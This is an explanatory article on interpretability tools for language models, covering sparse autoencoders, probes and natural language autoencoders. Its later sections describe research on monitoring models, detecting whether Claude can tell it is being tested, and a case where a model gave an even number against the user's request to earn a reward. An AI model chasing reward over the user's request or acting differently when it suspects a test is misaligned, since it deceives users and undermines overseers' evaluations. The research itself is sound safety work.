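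They picked 100 features at random from each dictionary and had a Llama model describe them. To test each description, the Llama model used it to judge whether the feature fired on marked tokens in a text. In the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. In the smallest models, the trained networks scored noticeably higher than the random ones. Bricken and colleagues had also found a clear difference in their one-layer model, so the test seems to separate trained from random networks least well in larger models, where researchers most need it to.

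A random network can produce features that are easy to describe because it still treats the same word in much the same way each time. Suppose that the input is a sum of a few features, *x* = *Dz*, where most entries of *z* are zero. If the network multiplies *x* by a random table of weights *W*, the result is

*Wx* = (*WD*)*z*

which contains the same few features in new directions. A dictionary can then find an entry for the word "stop", and the description "the word 'stop'" will predict it well. The nonlinear functions complicate this, but in toy experiments, Heap and colleagues found that random layers can preserve such structure and may even strengthen it. They left open which effect explains the results for transformers.

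These features are real properties of the input, but the model didn't learn them. They are also simpler than those in trained models, as Heap and colleagues showed by measuring how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens:

*H* = −Σₜ *p*ₜ log *p*ₜ

Here *p*ₜ is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token *t* in its top examples. With logarithms to base 2, a feature that fires on only one token has an entropy of 0, and one spread evenly over eight tokens has an entropy of 3. Entropy rose with depth in the trained models, but in the random models it was generally lower and did not rise.

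A Christmas feature should have a high entropy, because it should fire on "carol", "tinsel" and "Santa" as well as on "Christmas". But the control's features, which responded to noise, also had high entropies, and a polysemantic neuron would too. Entropy is therefore useful only alongside other evidence, and Heap and colleagues describe it as preliminary.

This weakens some of the evidence for dictionaries more than the rest. Cunningham and colleagues showed that their features scored higher than random directions, but they took the features and the directions from the same trained model, so the comparison couldn't show how much of the score depended on training. The evidence for the sadness feature in Claude 3 Sonnet is better, because removing the feature changed the model's answer.

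### Dictionaries that disagree

If a dictionary listed the concepts a model really uses, a second dictionary trained on the same activity should list the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by training pairs of dictionaries on the same data in the same order, varying only the random starting weights. They matched features one to one between the two dictionaries so that the average similarity was as high as possible. They called a feature "shared" if its encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of the same matched feature.

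Dictionaries trained on the same model shared 42% of about 33,000 features in a Pythia model with 160 million parameters, and 30% of about 131,000 in Llama 3 8B. Even when Paulo and Belrose trained nine dictionaries on the Pythia model, about 35% of the features in a typical dictionary had no match in any of the other eight.

The figures depend on how the dictionary is designed and trained. Autoencoders with the original sparsity penalty agreed more than TopK autoencoders, and earlier studies of small dictionaries for GPT-2 had found over 90% agreement. Agreement rose with longer training and fell with larger dictionaries. Shabalin and Piotrowski later found the same effect of dictionary size in transcoders.

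Many of the unmatched features had clear meanings. For example, one responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1. Its partner in the other dictionary responded to characters inside longer words, and the cosine similarity between the two was only 0.10. So an unmatched feature may be a real concept that the other dictionary missed, rather than an invention.

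It can also mean that both dictionaries found the same structure but divided it differently. Suppose a model represents a group of related meanings in a plane, and each dictionary covers that plane with three directions. One dictionary might place them at 0°, 120° and 240°, and the other at 60°, 180° and 300°. Every direction would then be 60° from its nearest counterpart, a cosine of 0.5, so none of the features would count as shared.

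*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) found evidence for this explanation in a larger study covering several models and types of dictionary. The features that reappeared across training runs accounted for most of the reconstruction of the model's activity. The others had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare surface patterns, but together they reflected low-dimensional structure that did reappear. This suggests that disagreement between runs is a bigger problem for rare words than for a broad concept such as sadness.

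Paulo and Belrose concluded that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up a model's activity, not a complete list of the features the model uses. A Christmas feature that appears in only one of nine dictionaries can still be good evidence that the model represents Christmas. It is much weaker evidence that Christmas has its own direction, since the other eight dictionaries divided the same activity without that feature.

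### When a general feature falls silent

A dictionary can also contain a feature for a concept and still miss many of the concept's occurrences. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin and colleagues (2024) studied features that seem to respond to words with a particular first letter. Sometimes the feature for a letter failed to fire on a word that began with it. A more specific feature, such as one for that word, carried the information about the letter instead, and the model used it when spelling the word. They called this feature absorption.

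The sparsity penalty encourages absorption. Suppose the model's activity at the word "lion" is the sum of two perpendicular directions of length 1, one for "starts with L" and one for lions. If the dictionary has an entry for each direction, both entries have an activation of 1, for a total of 2. If the lion entry instead points halfway between the two directions, it can reconstruct the same activity alone with an activation of √2, or about 1.41, and the entry for L can stay off. With *λ* at 0.1, this lowers the penalty from 0.20 to 0.14 without making the reconstruction worse.

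TopK dictionaries have a similar incentive, because absorption frees one of their limited number of active entries to represent something else.

Spelling is a convenient test because the right answer is always clear. *A is for Absorption* compared Gemma Scope, Google's public set of dictionaries for its Gemma 2 models, with probes trained on labelled examples to recognise first letters. No dictionary matched the probes, but dictionaries with roughly 25 to 100 active features per token came closest. Adjusting the dictionaries' size and sparsity reduced absorption but did not remove it.

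*SAEBench* (2025), a collection of tests for sparse autoencoders, measures absorption in four steps:

1. Train an ordinary probe on the model's activity to find a direction for each first letter.
2. Find the dictionary feature that best predicts the letter by itself.
3. Add further features only if each one clearly improves the prediction, to allow for a letter that has split into several features.
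4. Look for words where these main features represent less of the letter's direction than they should and other features make up the difference.

*Tree SAE* (2026), a later study that uses the same approach, requires an added feature to raise the F1 score by more than 0.03. The threshold matters because splitting and absorption can look alike. When a concept splits into one feature for capital L and another for small l, a researcher can find both and combine them. With absorption, the missing cases may be scattered over hundreds of features for individual words.

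A Christmas feature could have the same kind of gap. "Santa" almost always implies Christmas, so a separate Santa feature could activate instead of it wherever that name appears. Everything that activated the Christmas feature would still be about Christmas, so a list of its top-activating examples wouldn't show the gap. But a researcher who tested the feature on many surface forms would find that it doesn't respond to "Santa", one of the most obvious, and might wrongly conclude that the model doesn't connect Santa with Christmas.

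It is less clear how common such gaps are outside spelling. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends the first-letter test to families of related concepts. Paulo and Belrose found no absorption in their dictionaries for MLP layers, but note that the test was designed mainly for the residual stream and may not work well on MLP layers.

One remedy is the Matryoshka sparse autoencoder, which Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) describe in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained dictionaries of increasing size, each containing all the entries of the one before. Each dictionary has to reconstruct the model's activity using only its own entries.

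In the lion example, suppose that the small dictionary contains "starts with L" and only the large one contains "lion". If the entry for L stays silent, the small dictionary reconstructs nothing, and its squared error is 2. If the entry fires, the error is 1. Adding this error to the penalty reverses the advantage of absorption:

| Entries active on "lion" | Penalty alone | Penalty plus the small dictionary's error |
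|---|---|---|
| "Starts with L" and "lion" | 0.20 | 1.20 |
| "Lion" only | 0.14 | 2.14 |

Bussmann and colleagues found less absorption in Gemma 2 2B with this method, but reconstruction was slightly worse. The method depends on the general concept first appearing in a smaller dictionary than the specific concept does. If both first appear in the same dictionary, the penalty still favours absorption.

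### Why dictionaries can favour words over themes

A standard sparse autoencoder treats each token separately. Shuffling all the activity vectors in its training data would leave the average loss unchanged. Training therefore does not reward a feature for staying active throughout a passage on one topic, such as a wedding.

This matters because themes can be weak at any one token and still last for hundreds of tokens. Suppose that a feature contributes a component of strength *s* to the activity at one token, perpendicular to everything else. The dictionary chooses the activation *f* that minimises

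(*s* − *f*)² + *λf*

The loss is lowest when *f* = *s* − *λ*/2, or zero if *s* is smaller than *λ*/2. Using the feature lowers the loss by (*s* − *λ*/2)² compared with leaving it out.

If *λ* is 0.5, a word with a strength of 1 lowers the loss by 0.5625 each time it occurs. A theme with a strength of 0.3 lowers it by only 0.0025 per token, so it would have to be present on 225 times as many tokens to lower the total loss as much. A theme with a strength of 0.2 doesn't lower it at all, however long the passage is. Yet averaging the activity over 500 tokens could easily reveal that theme, because random variation would mostly cancel out.

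A dictionary may therefore leave out a theme that the model represents weakly and continuously, though the dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet contained many abstract features.

Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025) tried to correct this in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*. They added a term to the loss that encourages some of the features to have similar activations on neighbouring tokens, leaving the others free to follow individual words. They report smoother and more coherent features for meaning, with no loss in reconstruction quality. They trained partly for smoothness, so smoothness by itself is weak evidence that the features match the model's own concepts. The method might also be poorly suited to a feature for broken promises, which may matter only when a character breaks one.

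### Probes and simple baselines

Probes are the obvious alternative when a researcher already knows which concept to look for. The simplest kind doesn't even require training. It subtracts the model's average activity on text without the concept from its average activity on text with it:

*d* = mean(*x* with the concept) − mean(*x* without it)

The overlap between *d* and the activity at a new token then shows how strongly the concept is present.

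Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared such methods with sparse autoencoders in *AxBench*, using Gemma 2 models with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. The difference in means was among the best methods for detecting concepts, and the sparse autoencoders were not competitive. For steering, prompting the model to include the concept worked better than changing its activity with any of the methods.

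In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested dictionaries under conditions that should have suited them, such as very few training examples, wrong labels, and test data that differed from the training data. Probes that used dictionary features did better than ordinary probes on some datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods did not consistently improve results.

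Simple methods have also done well in safety research. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) pointed to Anthropic's work on whether a Claude Sonnet model could tell that it was being tested, where simple steering worked better than more complex methods. He used the example to explain why his team at Google DeepMind had stopped aiming for a complete understanding of models.

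These comparisons favour probes on the task they are designed for, which is detecting a concept after training on labelled examples of it. Dictionaries are trained without labels, so they can also find concepts that nobody would have thought to label, such as base64 that encodes readable text.

A probe can also mislead researchers about what a model has learned. The random networks that Heap and colleagues studied preserve a lot of information about which word they received. A probe trained on such a network could probably learn to recognise "tinsel", "carol" and "Santa", and so detect many passages about Christmas even though the network has learned nothing about Christmas. Running the same probe on an untrained copy of the model would show how much of its accuracy comes from the words alone.

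Even a probe that does much better on the trained model shows only that the concept can be read from the model's activations. Researchers would still need steering to find out whether the model uses the concept.

### Translating activity into English

Since 2024, several teams have trained language models to describe another model's activity in words. One type of these models, the activation oracle, learns to answer questions about the activity, but only from examples where researchers know what the activity should contain. Even so, *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that such oracles can recover information very different from their training data, including secrets that researchers had trained into a model.

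Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, removed the need for such answers. Their method, developed at Anthropic, replaces the dictionary of a sparse autoencoder with English text:

1. A copy of the model, called the verbaliser, receives the activity vector *h* where it would normally receive the vector for a word, and writes a short description.
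2. A second copy, cut off at the layer where *h* came from, reads only the description and tries to reconstruct *h*. This is the reconstructor.
3. Training rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions, and adjusts the reconstructor to make its errors smaller.

The team measured success by the share of variation that the reconstruction explains:

1 − (average of |*h* − *h*′|²) / (average of |*h* − *h̄*|²)

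where *h*′ is the reconstruction and *h̄* is the average activity. A score of 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and 1 is perfect.

The verbaliser wrote nonsense if the team started from plain copies of the model, so they first trained both parts on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of text passages. The verbaliser learned to produce each summary from the model's activity at the end of the passage, and the reconstructor learned to produce that activity from the summary. Scores were about 0.3 to 0.4 after this step and between 0.6 and 0.8 after the main training.

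The reward depends only on the reconstruction, so a false sentence can raise it as much as a true one. The two copies could also develop a private code. To check for this, the team reworded the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The scores fell only slightly, so the reconstructor seems to rely mostly on the ordinary meaning of the text.

Made-up details are a much bigger problem. The team had another model check each claim about the input against the text, and found that a substantial share were false. This share stayed about the same throughout training. For example, one description included the false claim that a passage about Korean historical records mentioned the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a real set of royal annals. Claims about the general theme were more often right than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring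 tokens were more reliable. Deleting a true claim tended to harm the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but not consistently enough to identify individual false claims.

These errors matter fairly little in a search for abstract concepts, because a wrong name is less serious than a wrong theme. The harder problem is that researchers can check claims about the text but not about how the model processes it.

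Steering provides a partial check. When Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a rhyming couplet, the description of its activity at the end of the first line mentioned a rabbit. The team changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and made similar changes to the rest of the description, reconstructed the activity from both versions, and added the difference to the model's activity. The model then ended the poem with a mouse or a house in about half of the attempts. In another experiment, the model had learned from its instructions that even numbers would earn a reward, and it gave an even number although the user had asked for an odd one. After the team changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, the model gave odd numbers more often. The second experiment is better evidence of a concept, because neither "reward" nor "penalty" appears in the answer.

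The post *how robust are natural language autoencoders* reports a more worrying result for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. When training started from deliberately bad summaries, such as a claim that a baking recipe was about dogs, the system reconstructed the model's activity almost as well as a normally trained system did, although 99.3% of its statements were implausible. Even with normal summaries, the share of plausible statements fell from 21% to 7.6% during training.

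So a good reconstruction doesn't guarantee a true description, and the descriptions may stay sensible largely because of the initial summaries. This result is compatible with Anthropic's finding that descriptions became more informative during training, because a description can gain both useful information and false statements. The two teams also studied different models, and the effect may be weaker in larger ones.

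Another objection is that the verbaliser may work out what the text said and describe that, without revealing anything about how the model processed it. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tests this with models that researchers had trained to hint at a secret word without ever saying it. Three versions of the same model, each with a different secret, received the same text, but the verbaliser gave three different answers, which the text alone can't explain. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) subtracted the original model's activity from that of the version with a secret and had the verbaliser describe the difference. This recovered the secret word for most of the models they tested.

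There is also evidence that descriptions can contain information that the model doesn't give when asked. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested how well Qwen3-8B could guess the age group of a blogger, the period of a book or the native language of a student writing in English. With almost all of 32 ways of asking, the model guessed more accurately from descriptions of its activity at four to eight points in the text than from the text itself. But the verbaliser is a trained copy of the same model, so it may have made some of these inferences itself. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* discusses other results in which descriptions drew on the verbaliser's processing instead of the original model's.

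Anthropic has used the method mainly to find out whether Claude Opus 4.6 can tell that it is being tested, a concept that can be present without any particular word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took descriptions at 50 random points in each conversation and flagged the conversation if at least one description referred to a test. If 1% of descriptions were false alarms and the errors were independent, this would wrongly flag 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%, of conversations. The method actually flagged only two of 50 ordinary coding conversations, and both were about designing tests. It flagged more conversations in actual tests and fewer when the team made those tests more realistic, even where the model had written almost nothing about being tested.

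In December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced that it had moved away from trying to explain neural networks completely and towards work that could improve safety within about 18 months. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) partly attributes the change to models doing more reasoning without writing it down, which makes it riskier to rely on their written output. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, while translating its activity into text was becoming practical. Anthropic already runs monitors built on such tools, but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main defence against a misbehaving model.
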